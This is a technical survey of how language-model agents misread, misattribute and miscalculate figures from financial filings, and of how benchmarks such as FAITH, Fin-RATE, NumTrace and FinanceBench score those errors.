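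An agent that calculates with code still has to choose the formula. US accounting rules do not define free cash flow, for example, and analysts differ on whether to subtract software costs, lease payments or acquisitions. *FinInteract* (2026) collects 173 questions about US and Chinese filings, each with several plausible readings, typically about four. It classifies 94 of them as mainly ambiguous about the entity, such as which part of a group the question means, and 63 as ambiguous about the metric. An agent that picks one reading without telling the user can do every calculation correctly and still not answer the question the user meant.

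*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested reading and calculation together, but not retrieval. The researchers took sentences from the management discussion in annual reports filed in 2024, hid one number in each and asked models to recover it. They gave the models the section's tables, the sentence introducing each table and the sentences before and after the gap. *FAITH* counts every wrong answer as an intrinsic hallucination, meaning a misstatement of the supplied text. The grading allows for rounding and different number formats.

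The main test has 2,406 hidden numbers from 453 companies. To make sure that each could be recovered, the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged answerable. In a trial on nine companies, human experts agreed with 276 of the 287 items that the three models accepted. The error rates for the main test were:

| Model | All items | Direct lookup (1,606) | Same measure compared across periods or categories (635) | Two measures (135) | Three or more measures, or several steps (10) |
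|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 17.4% | 5.9% | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 8.2% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.8% | 8.9% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 7 of 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.0% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 46.7% | 9 of 10 |

The paper's warning that the best models fail on 10% to 20% of multi-step calculations is based on the ten items in the last column. One of Claude's figures must be a misprint, because an error rate of 17.4% on comparisons is too high to fit its overall rate of 4.4%. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the calculations get harder, since Gemini and Llama did better on calculations with two measures than on lookups. The paper also used the first three models in the table to choose the items, and it excluded items on which they disagreed, which were probably harder.

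Many of Llama's errors were in scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". If the graders had ignored these, its accuracy would have risen from 37.0% to 57.7%. But Llama gave the right unit for 95% of the items in the nine-company trial and only 43% in the main test. A gap that large suggests that some of the errors came from how the model formatted its answers.

In one item, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 used a formula that left out the mortgage. A property fund had bought 90% of a venture that owned a shopping center costing $62.1 million, and the hidden number was the price of the fund's stake. Both models took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. A table elsewhere gave an 18.1% owner's share of the debt as $7.2 million, which implies a total debt of about $39.7 million. Gemini subtracted that from the purchase price, took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million and got the correct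 answer, $20.2 million.

### Questions that span years or companies

Analysts usually want to know how a figure such as free cash flow has changed over time and how it compares with a competitor's. *Fin-RATE* includes both kinds of comparison in its 7,500 questions, which are based on 2,472 filings by 43 companies from 2020 to 2025. A third of the questions concern details in a single passage, a third follow one company over several years and a third compare companies in the same sector. The questions that follow one company require an average of 3.0 passages, and those that compare companies require an average of 5.6.

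The researchers tested 17 models: three closed ones from OpenAI (two with web search), ten general open models and four that developers had adapted to finance. They first gave the models the correct passages, so any error had to come from reading, reasoning or writing. They then gave four of the models the top five passages from a search instead. In the table, the first percentage is for the correct passages and the second is for the best of five search methods.

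| | One passage | Several years | Several companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4% | 85.9% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.0% → 26.2% | 43.5% → 18.8% | 43.6% → 10.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% → 23.8% | 19.7% → 5.6% | 13.5% → 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.1% → 8.2% | 8.2% → 1.6% | 3.1% → 1.0% |
| Fin-R1 (adapted to finance) | 57.5% → 10.8% | 9.7% → 3.0% | 3.3% → 1.2% |

When given passages to work from, the 17 models averaged 28.8% accuracy on questions about a single passage, 14.4% on questions across years and 10.1% on questions across companies. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) Accuracy varied widely between models. Fin-R1 scored highest of all the models on single passages, but its accuracy fell steeply on the other two types of question, while GPT-5 did equally well on all three.

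These percentages are low partly because an answer counts as correct only if it is complete as well as accurate. On single passages, 41% of GPT-5's answers were sound but incomplete, and only 15% contained errors or contradictions. Three LLM judges graded the answers, and their combined verdicts agreed with those of human graders about 89% to 90% of the time. All three judges were also among the models tested, with GPT-5 tested in its web-search version.

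The benchmark divides search failures into three types: no correct passage found, a correct passage ranked too low, and a correct passage surrounded by misleading ones. In comparisons between companies, the search found no correct passage 75.4% of the time. In 57.6% of questions about several companies, it did not find evidence for every company, so the model had to compare a company it had read about with one it had not. In questions about several years, low ranking accounted for 7.6% of cases and misleading passages for 5.0%, often because a similar paragraph from another year was retrieved instead of the correct one.

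*Fin-RATE*'s conclusion that retrieval is the main bottleneck seems too strong for GPT-5, the best model. Even when it was given the correct passages, GPT-5 missed full marks on 56% of the comparisons between companies. That share rose by another 33 percentage points when it had to search for the passages. The increase is approximate because the search test used a sample of 500 questions of each type, and GPT-5 had web search only in the test that supplied the passages.

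Even with the correct passages, models made errors, often by mixing up companies or years. One answer credited the water company Cadiz with another company's improvement in liquidity and used 2021 data to describe 2020. Another had the right percentages, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years, which reversed the trend. The judges also recorded 22,885 invented attributes of companies in 42,500 answers to comparison questions. This count is probably high because it includes every error reported by at least one of the three judges.

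### Long inputs and distracting passages

The harder questions in *Fin-RATE* also came with much more text. The average input was about 800 words for questions on a single passage, 36,000 for those on several years and 44,000 for those on several companies. The fall in accuracy may come partly from length, and the benchmark can't separate that effect from the difficulty of the questions themselves.

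Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of input length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant text in between. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce the facts word for word for 970 out of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank spaces.

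The results for larger models were uneven. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, Gemini gained 6, and neither lost points on simple sums. Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on general knowledge. Claude's results for sums and coding are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error. All these models date from 2024, and current models may perform much better. Asking GPT-4o to recite the relevant facts before answering improved its score on another long-input test by up to 4%.

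A related claim is that models overlook facts in the middle of a long input. Nelson Liu and colleagues popularized this "lost in the middle" effect in 2023 by moving the correct document up and down a list. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reanalyzes their data and finds that, for one model, position mattered more than the number of documents. When the correct document came first, increasing the total from 10 to 30 made almost no difference.

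Later studies disagree about the shape and size of the effect, and their results don't fit a simple rule about the middle of the input. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that models usually remember the end of the input better than the beginning, but it also reports a case of the reverse. In *LongCrafter* (2026), accuracy depended on the training data. Some models found the correct document almost every time wherever it was in a list of 20, while the accuracy of others fell to 71% or 40% as the document moved toward the end.

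Some newer models still do worse when material is in the middle of a long input. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed each school mathematics problem in the middle of about 8,000 tokens of other material. Kimi K2.5 solved 40% of the problems and MiMo-V2-Flash 22%. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. However, this test put the task itself in the middle, whereas a financial agent's question is usually at one end of the input and only the evidence is in the middle.

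In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found that the position of a passage made only a marginal difference when the passages came from real search programs. Their tests come closest to the conditions of a financial agent, although their three benchmarks are not financial. More than 60% of the questions had at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten. A position that makes a model overlook the right passage also makes it overlook a misleading one, so the two effects largely cancel out. Arranging passages to suit a model's positional bias worked no better than shuffling them.

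For filings, the choice of passages probably matters more than their order. Last year's cash flow statement can easily mislead a model because it has the right company, the right line item and a believable number. GPT-4o answered more questions correctly when the search method by Choe and colleagues gave it an average of 3.7 passages instead of 10, although better selection and shorter input both contributed.

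### What better retrieval can and cannot fix

Better retrieval can fix errors that occur because the model never received the right page. It can filter by company and period before comparing text, keep headings and units attached to every part of a table, fetch the notes along with the financial statement, and search again when evidence for one company is missing. The gain could be large, since GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42% with the best search to 66% when it was given the correct pages.

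Even with the correct pages, GPT-4o got about a third of the questions wrong. In tests by Kobeissi and Langlais, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B produced a matching number for only 34% of 50 calculation questions when it had the right page. Newer and larger models read much better. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 95.6% of the hidden numbers in the *FAITH* test by Zhang and colleagues. As reading improves, retrieval will probably account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

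Retrieving the latest report doesn't settle whether free cash flow should include software costs, or prevent a model from describing a 2.3% rise as a surge. Someone still has to work out whether a line in that report means the same as the line with the same name a year earlier.

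## Can a correctly copied number still be a wrong claim?

At the end of 2022, the investment group Point72 held 2,854,645 shares of the video game publisher Take-Two Interactive. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for the group's holding as part of their benchmark, *NumTrace*, it answered 256. The model had copied that number exactly from a Form 13F, the quarterly report in which investment managers list their holdings, but the form came from only one of the three managers whose shares make up the total. The main manager, Point72 Asset Management, held 2,853,340 shares, according to the data aggregator Trendlyne's page *Historical shareholding details of Point72 Asset Management, L.P. holdings in Take-Two Interactive*.

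The question included an instruction to count Point72's own reports and those of any affiliated managers that report part of its holdings, so its wording did not cause the error. In the record of the model's work, the error first appears in the extraction step, where the model quoted the small manager's row.

### What a number refers to

Zhu and colleagues describe what a number refers to (its binding) with five details: entity, concept, period, unit and scope. For example, one reference answer in the benchmark gives the value of Oaktree Capital Management's (entity) position in a particular security (concept) in the fourth quarter of 2024 (period) in US dollars (unit), and covers Oaktree's own report rather than a group's (scope). XBRL tags already identify the first four. The researchers added scope to separate one manager from a group, or one executive's pension balance from the whole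 company's.

The agents got each of these details wrong at least once while copying the number correctly:

| Detail | What the agent reported | What the question asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Entity and scope | One manager's 256 Take-Two shares (GPT-6 Astra) | The Point72 group's 2,854,645 shares |
| Concept | Exxon Mobil's long-term debt due within a year, $4,892 million (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) | All debt due within a year, $4,955 million, including $63 million of bank loans |
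| Period | Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt in a first-quarter report, $7,832 million (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | The same item at the end of fiscal 2026, $9,227 million |
| Unit | "$0.54 million" of deferred pay at JPMorgan (Claude Opus 5.5) | $542 |

Each claim receives three separate verdicts. The value verdict depends on whether the claim's digits match the number in the cited source, allowing for rounding. If the agent calculated the number, the inputs must match their sources and the arithmetic must be right. This check ignores scale, so a number that is wrong by a factor of a thousand still passes.

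The binding verdict depends on whether the number refers to the same thing in the source as in the claim. The support verdict depends on whether the source is an official filing that no later one has replaced, and whether it backs both the number and its binding. GPT-6 Astra's 256 shares pass on value but fail on binding because the entity and scope are wrong, and therefore also fail on support.

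### Right number, wrong account

Zhu and colleagues call a claim that passes on value and fails on binding a "right number, wrong account" error. Let Vᵢ be 1 if claim i passes on value and 0 if it fails, and let Bᵢ do the same for binding. The error rate over N scored claims is

r = (1/N) · Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ)

Each term in the sum is 1 only if the number is right and the binding is wrong.

Suppose an agent makes ten claims about the invented company with $4.2 billion in revenue. Seven are correct. One gives the 2024 operating cash flow, $570.1 million, as the 2025 figure. Another gives revenue for the first nine months as revenue for the full year. In the last, the agent gets the company, item, year and unit right but miscopies the full year's revenue as $4.3 billion.

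Of the ten claims, nine pass on value, eight on binding and seven on both. Two claims have the right number but the wrong account, so r is 20%, which is the share that pass on value (90%) minus the share that pass on both (70%).

Subtracting the binding pass rate from the value pass rate gives 10%, which is wrong here. It would be right only if the agent had made its copying mistake in a claim that also had the wrong binding, for example by miscopying the nine-month revenue. Eight claims would then be correct, and the pass rates would still be 90% and 80%. In general, if a is the value pass rate and b is the binding pass rate, r can be anywhere from max(0, a − b) to min(a, 1 − b), so an evaluation has to keep both verdicts for each claim to calculate r.

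### How the agents did

The benchmark has 540 questions. Of these, 220 concern managers' holdings on Form 13F, 200 concern executives' deferred pay, and 120 concern debt, earnings per share and fourth-quarter results in financial statements. All three agents answered each question once, without web access, following the benchmark's four fixed steps from retrieval to writing. A rule-based program, not an LLM judge, then extracted and scored the numbers in their reports.

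| Share of scored claims | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on value | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Pass on binding | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Pass on support | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Right number, wrong account | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |

Binding pass rates varied widely by type of question:

| Binding pass rate | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
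|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 98.2% | 99.3% | 92.5% |
| Deferred pay | 99.0% | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| All 13F questions | 81.8% | 82.7% | 65.4% |
| 13F: one manager's position | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| 13F: a group's combined position | 48.5% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

Group holdings account for 11% of the questions but 44% of the wrong-account errors. In half of these errors, the agent gave one manager's position as the group's. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the insurer Prudential's group holding in Broadcom as 23,240,649 shares. That was the holding of Prudential's affiliate Jennison Associates, while the group held 28,526,203. The reported figure was 19% too low, which is much harder to notice than an answer of 256 shares.

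Missing XBRL tags don't explain the pattern, because the agents read plain text with no tags in it. The deferred-pay tables mostly lack tags too, yet the agents did about as well on them as on financial statements.

Among claims that fail at least one of the three checks, wrong-account errors make up 82% for Claude Opus 5.5, 77% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These shares depend partly on how the researchers separated value errors from binding errors. They counted errors of scale and correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as binding errors.

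DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made an error of the second kind when asked how the three largest holdings of the investment bank Jefferies had changed in value. It subtracted $1.73 million from $245.26 million and correctly got $243.54 million. But those figures were for Alphabet shares. Jefferies' largest holding was in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and the value of that holding had risen by $70.7 million. Most people would call this a wrong answer rather than a mislabeled number. Excluding claims that failed only because a correctly calculated result did not match the reference value lowers the shares to 72%, 62% and 54%.

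The same choice affects the breakdown by type. Concept errors make up 64% of all wrong-account errors, but 179 of the 394 errors are in that category only because a correct calculation didn't match the reference value, so the category doesn't measure how often agents confuse two similar accounting items.

### The filing rules behind the traps

Form 13F is difficult because some of what a number means depends on rules that do not appear beside it.

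The switch from thousands of dollars to dollars in January 2023 depended on when a report was filed, not on the quarter it covered. A report for September 2022 filed on time is therefore in thousands of dollars, and the report for December 2022 is in dollars. According to the SEC's guidance, an amendment to a report for March 2022 is also in dollars if the manager filed it after the change.

The passages the agents read gave each holding's filing date but not the unit of its value. An agent that does not know the rule can still work out the unit by dividing the value by the number of shares. Jefferies reported 781,593 Alphabet shares with a value of 245,263,869, which is about $314 a share if the value is in dollars and $314,000 if it is in thousands.

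Managers also report values in the wrong unit. The SEC's *Electronic Submission of Applications for Orders Under the Advisers Act* (2022), the rule that changed the unit, cites a data company's comment that incorrect rounding was one of the most common errors on the form because many managers were reporting in dollars before the change. In 13 of the benchmark's quarterly reports, the unit required by the rule conflicts with share prices. The reference answers still follow the rule, so an agent that notices and corrects a manager's mistake could lose credit.

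An amendment is either a restatement, which replaces the manager's whole report, or an addition of holdings that were missing from it. An agent will count most positions twice if it adds a restatement to the original report, and lose most of the portfolio if it treats an addition as a replacement. The SEC's *Form 13F Data Sets*, a guide to the bulk data, warns that the data include amendments and may contain redundancies and inconsistencies. In May 2023, Point72 restated its report for the end of 2022, according to another aggregator's page, Blarkad's *Point72 Asset Management, L.P. Q4 2022 13F-HR/A Holdings*.

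Group totals are the hardest part. The SEC's *Form 13F* (2022) requires only one manager to report securities over which several managers share control. This prevents double counting, but it can spread a group's holdings over several managers' reports. A column in each report identifies the other managers by number, and a list on the summary page gives their names. To find a group's total, an agent has to follow these references, collect the right reports and add up the rows that belong to the group.

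### How reliable are the rates?

The researchers examined 224 claims by Claude Opus 5.5 that the scoring program had failed, and found that the program was wrong about 172 of them. For example, it misread time periods written in ordinary language and counted refusals as missing answers. Fixing such errors raised Claude Opus 5.5's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the model's answers had not changed. This 23-point gain is more than twice the gap between the best and worst agents in the final results.

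The debugging could also have made the scores too generous, since it started from failed claims and would tend to miss wrong claims that the program had passed. To check for errors in both directions, a financial analyst compared 360 claims with the filings, half of which had passed every check and half of which had failed at least one. Weighted to represent all scored claims, the results for binding were:

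| Binding pass rate | Program's verdicts on the sample | Analyst's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84.0% | 80.7% |

Overall, about 20% of the claims the program failed on binding should have passed, and about 5% of those it passed should have failed. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than GPT-6 Astra by the analyst's verdicts, but the sample is too small to say which is better. The analyst saw labels from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced some verdicts.

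The value check was even less reliable when it failed a claim. The analyst judged 26 of 31 such claims correct. The program therefore probably overcounts copying errors, which strengthens the conclusion that the remaining errors are mostly about meaning.

For group holdings, the true results are probably worse than the published ones. Of the 14 group claims in the sample that the program passed on binding, the analyst judged 11 wrong. Of the 59 that it failed, the analyst judged only one correct. If the same proportions held for all group claims, only about 10% would have the right binding, instead of the published 42% to 49%. This estimate is rough because it rests on so few claims.

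The group questions also draw on only nine usable groups. Allowing for this, Zhu and colleagues give a range of 22% to 64% for GPT-6 Astra's binding pass rate on these questions, and similarly wide ranges for the other two. In 24 of the 60 questions, no other member's holdings count toward the total, so an agent that always gave the main manager's own position would be right 40% of the time. The researchers also chose managers whose filings contained amendments, shared reporting and other features that are easy to misread, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents misread 13F reports in general.

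Comparisons between agents are even weaker because the agents did not answer the same questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra declined to give about 17% to 18% of the requested figures, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash declined 3%. Some of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's extra errors may come from questions that the others declined. The program also could not score 37% of the numbers that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, compared with 4% for GPT-6 Astra and 21% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mostly because it had no reference data for the cited source. The researchers therefore do not rank the agents.

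Some errors began with the search. In a separate trial with standard queries, six searches found all the necessary passages for 57% of the questions, but for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest holdings. The agents wrote their own queries, so their results may have differed. An agent that finds one manager's report and misses the others cannot calculate the group's total, but it can still avoid an unsupported claim by stating that the figure covers only one manager.

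The reference answers also have limits because they depend on 216 written rules, of which 194 are the researchers' own choices and 22 come from an outside authority such as the SEC. A programmer who wrote new code from the rules got the same result for 443 of 444 answers, which shows that the code follows the rules but not that the rules are right. The exact error rates are therefore much less certain than the general finding that copied numbers often have the wrong meaning, which seems solid because the analyst also found wrong-account errors in 131 of the 152 claims judged to be failing.

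### What simpler checks miss

Checking that the number appears in the source can't find these errors, because the number does appear there. The check doesn't cover the company name, the column heading or the report's coverage, which determine what the number means. It is also weak in long filings, where a wrong figure may match an unrelated number by chance. Checking the unit as well would catch some errors of scale, but would not help with the 256 shares.

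Comparison with a reference answer works much better. It would reject 337 (90%) of the 374 wrong-account errors for which the benchmark has a numerical reference value. But it would not show whether the agent miscopied the number, used the wrong unit or took the number from the wrong report, and those problems need different fixes.

The other 37 claims match the reference value even though their binding is wrong. Most concern deferred pay and use a figure from the wrong year. For one question about Apple's 2022 limit on deferred pay, the agent took the 50% figure from the 2024 document. The answer was correct only because the limit was the same in both years, and the cited document did not support it.

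A larger problem is that an analyst who asks an agent a new question has no reference answer. A binding check could in principle use XBRL facts or filing rules instead to establish what the source number means. Zhu and colleagues have not tested such a checker, and their scoring program uses reference answers to match claims to questions and to judge calculated results. To catch the Point72 error, a checker would have to identify the other managers in the group and find their reports, which GPT-6 Astra failed to do.

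## How are answers from retrieved documents scored for factual error?

Long financial answers are usually partly right, so a single verdict of right or wrong is not very informative. Evaluators instead split an answer into claims, score each one and combine the scores. For RAG systems, they usually compare the claims with the retrieved passages.

Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, adapted five language models to finance and published the instructions for the LLM judge that scored them. The judge works in four steps:

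1. It splits the answer into factual claims of up to 120 characters.
2. It looks for evidence for each claim in the retrieved passages and copies up to two short quotes.
3. It labels the claim *supported* if the passages clearly back it, *contradicted* if they explicitly refute it, *unsupported* if they contain no matching evidence, and *ambiguous* if the evidence is unclear or covers only part of the claim.
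4. It counts the labels and calculates a score.

Suppose the passages about the invented company contain its 2025 income statement, which shows revenue of $4.2 billion, and a remark by management that growth reflected higher prices and volumes. The claim "revenue was $4.2 billion in 2025" is supported, and "revenue was $4.3 billion in 2025" is contradicted. A claim about the number of employees is unsupported because neither passage includes that information. "Price increases account for most of the rise" is ambiguous because management said that prices contributed but not by how much.

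### How the formula changes the score

Now suppose a judge labels 20 claims and finds 14 supported, 3 ambiguous, 2 unsupported and 1 contradicted. An evaluator could report any of these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support rate | 14 / 20 | 70% |
| Support rate without ambiguous claims | 14 / 17 | 82% |
| Faithfulness, as Caillaut and colleagues define it | (14 + 3) / 20 | 85% |
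| Unsupported or contradicted claims | 3 / 20 | 15% |
| Contradicted claims only | 1 / 20 | 5% |

The judge is instructed to report the support rate, but Caillaut and colleagues count ambiguous claims as supported in their published faithfulness scores. This is lenient for financial work, where a claim may have the right number but an unclear year. Such a claim is only partly supported, and it may be wrong because of the year.

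The support rate also depends on how the evaluator averages and how the judge divides answers into claims. Suppose one answer has 16 claims, 13 of them supported, and another has 4, 1 of them supported. Pooling the claims gives 70%, while averaging the two answers' rates gives 53%. If the judge had split two of the six unsupported claims in half, the pooled rate would have been 14 out of 22, or 64%.

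Some evaluators leave whole types of error out of their hallucination rates. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on questions about 495 annual reports. If a model took a real number from the wrong year or line of a table, the judge counted this as an error but not a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 0.08%, but it failed to answer 23% of the questions correctly and completely, excluding those for which the search had failed. By this rule, GPT-6 Astra's answer of 256 Take-Two shares would not count as a hallucination either.

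Requiring a complete answer can change the score even more. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored the same 615 questions in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 88.4% under "standard" scoring and 49.6% under "complete answer" scoring. Claude Fable 5 got 88.0% and 50.9%, so the order of the two models reversed.

### Where claim-level scoring came from

An influential early version is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people, then paid freelancers to split the texts into single facts and check them against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. For an answer y with a set of facts A, the score is

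f(y) = (number of facts in A that the source supports) / |A|

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y), the share of facts in an answer that the reference source supports, over the questions the model answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity's search-based system scored 71.5%. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic version, which estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. It could be wrong about individual facts more often than that, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score.

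The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the source never contradicts itself. A later open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), keeps these assumptions. They fit biographies fairly well but fit filings badly, because analysts can disagree about whether evidence supports "mainly because of price increases", a wrong revenue figure usually matters more than a wrong founding date, and a restated figure contradicts the original.

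*Ragas* (2023) introduced RAGAS, which checks an answer against the retrieved passages instead of an outside source such as Wikipedia. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) describes its two prompts for faithfulness. The first has a language model turn each sentence into one or more statements, and the second has it judge whether the passages support each statement, yes or no. Faithfulness is the share of statements that get a yes. The prompts have no label for ambiguous claims, so a judge could score the 20 claims above anywhere from 70% to 85%.

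The score also depends on whether the judge checks a statement against all the documents together or each one separately. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) uses RAGAS but checks each statement against one document at a time, because the documents together are too long for the judge. A correct growth rate calculated from two annual reports could fail that check, since neither report would support it alone.

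Cheng Niu and colleagues published RAGTruth, a collection of hallucinations, in 2024. Developers use it to build systems that detect unsupported content in RAG answers. It covers several subject areas, but according to *K-FinHallu*, the benchmark for Korean finance, it treats each response separately, so it misses errors that depend on earlier parts of a conversation.

### What faithfulness leaves out

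Faithfulness is only one of several things an evaluator can measure, and each measure misses errors that another would catch:

| Measure | What the evaluator compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval quality | The passages found with the passages needed | A model that misreads the right passage |
| Faithfulness | The answer with the passages found | A passage that is outdated or about the wrong company |
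| Correctness | The answer with a reference answer | A correct answer with no evidence behind it |
| Citation quality | Each claim with the passages it cites | An important fact that the answer omits |

Retrieval and citations each have two scores, precision and recall. If a question needs two passages and the search returns five, including one of the two, retrieval recall is 50% and precision is 20%. If cited passages support 8 of an answer's 10 claims, citation recall is 80%. If 9 of its 12 citations support the claims they are attached to, citation precision is 75%. Software such as *ragR* (2026) reports retrieval scores next to faithfulness to help developers tell whether an error came from the search or from the model's reading of the passages.

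*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that an answer can be faithful to the wrong document. If the search returns the invented company's 2024 report but not the later restatement, an answer that gives the old revenue figure scores 100% for faithfulness and zero for correctness. A judge given only the retrieved passages cannot detect the error.

An answer can be correct but lack adequate evidence. In *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark for financial search agents, 17.48% of the attempts that reached the correct answer lacked a complete chain of evidence.

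Caillaut and colleagues measure correctness with a second set of labels. A claim in the answer is *correct* if it matches the reference, *incorrect* if it conflicts with it and *extra* if the reference doesn't mention it. A claim that appears only in the reference is *missing*. The formulas are:

- accuracy = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)
- completeness = correct / (correct + incorrect + missing)
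- error rate = incorrect / (correct + incorrect + extra)

An answer with 4 correct claims, 1 incorrect claim and 3 extra ones, and nothing missing, has an accuracy of 50%, a completeness of 80% and an error rate of 12.5%. The extra claims lower its accuracy even if they are true. By these formulas, accuracy and the error rate can't add up to more than 100%. The published averages for the original Llama 70B model are 87% and 34%, so at least one of them must have been calculated differently.

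A correctness score also depends on the quality of the reference answers. Caillaut and colleagues found that their finance-adapted models' answers were 14 to 17 percentage points more faithful to the passages than the reference answers, and concluded that a lower correctness score does not necessarily mean a worse answer.

Spörer describes a question about Unilever's business segments in 2021 that only 2 of 20 models got right. The reference answer listed five areas for strategic growth, such as prestige beauty and plant-based foods. The retrieved text also contained the company's three formal reporting segments: Beauty & Personal Care, Foods & Refreshment and Home Care. Many analysts would expect those three, so a model could be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

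### FinanceBench, then and now

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,231 questions about the filings of 40 US-listed companies. The researchers tested models on 150 of the questions and labeled every answer by hand as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer. They scored whole answers rather than individual claims, and counted a right answer as incorrect if its reasoning contradicted the evidence.

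The settings differed in how much help the model had in finding that evidence:

| Setting | Model | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | GPT-4-Turbo | 9% | 3% | 88% |
| One search index for all filings | GPT-4-Turbo | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| | Llama 2 | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| A separate index for each filing | GPT-4-Turbo | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| | Llama 2 | 41% | 54% | 5% |
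| The filing in the model's input | GPT-4-Turbo | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| | Claude 2 | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| The correct pages supplied | GPT-4-Turbo | 85% | 15% | 0% |

The best-known result from FinanceBench is that GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval got 81% of the questions wrong or refused to answer them. In that test, which used one index for all filings, the model gave 20 wrong answers and failed to answer 101 times. Most of the 81% were therefore unanswered questions, probably because the search had not found the right page. Spörer gives 19% as the best model's accuracy on FinanceBench, but that is GPT-4-Turbo's score in the single-index setting only.

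Llama 2 also answered 19% correctly with the shared index, but it gave 104 wrong answers. Excluding refusals, GPT-4-Turbo got 59% right and Llama 2 got 22%. An analyst would much rather have GPT-4-Turbo's results, since a refusal causes some delay while a wrong figure may go unnoticed. FActScore also excludes refusals. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, and counting those as zero would lower its score from 58.3% to 50.0%.

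Accuracy also depended on the order of the question and the filing. With the filing in its input, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy was 79% when the question came after the filing and 25% when it came before.

Scores are now much higher. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5-mini search repeatedly, look for terms within a filing and open selected parts. It answered 92% of the 150 questions correctly, compared with 94% when the researchers gave it the right pages. They list a score of 24% for traditional RAG, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from letting the model keep searching. Repeated searching used 7.8 times as many tokens per question as a single search.

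The 2023 and 2026 results are not strictly comparable, because Suresh and colleagues searched 84 filings and the original shared index covered 360. But scores are now so high that the benchmark can do little to separate good systems. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reference answers are disputable, so a few of the remaining errors may not be errors. The 150 questions have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training.

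### Planted errors in Korean conversations

Researchers need answers with known errors to test a scoring method. *K-FinHallu* creates them by altering correct answers. GPT-4o first wrote both the customer's and the assistant's turns in 202 conversations based on documents from Korea's financial regulator and consumer agency. For the assistant's turns, it received the passage containing the answer, with the relevant text marked. Each conversation had four to eight exchanges, some of which referred back to earlier ones.

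GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each planted one error in every conversation, changing as few words as possible. There were five types:

- **Contradictory:** the answer has a wrong number, financial term or qualifying word, or conflicts with an earlier answer.
- **Unverifiable:** the answer includes an invented detail or an opinion.
- **Irrelevant:** the answer ignores a condition in the question or addresses something else.
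- **False acceptance:** the answer stays the same, but similar passages without the evidence replace the original ones.
- **False refusal:** a refusal replaces the answer, although the passages contain the evidence.

People reviewed all the altered answers and revised them where necessary. The finished test has 404 faithful samples and 404 with an error. The researchers asked models to decide which were which:

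| Model | Flagged answers that had an error (precision) | Errors that the model flagged (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 87.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.5% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 95.8% |

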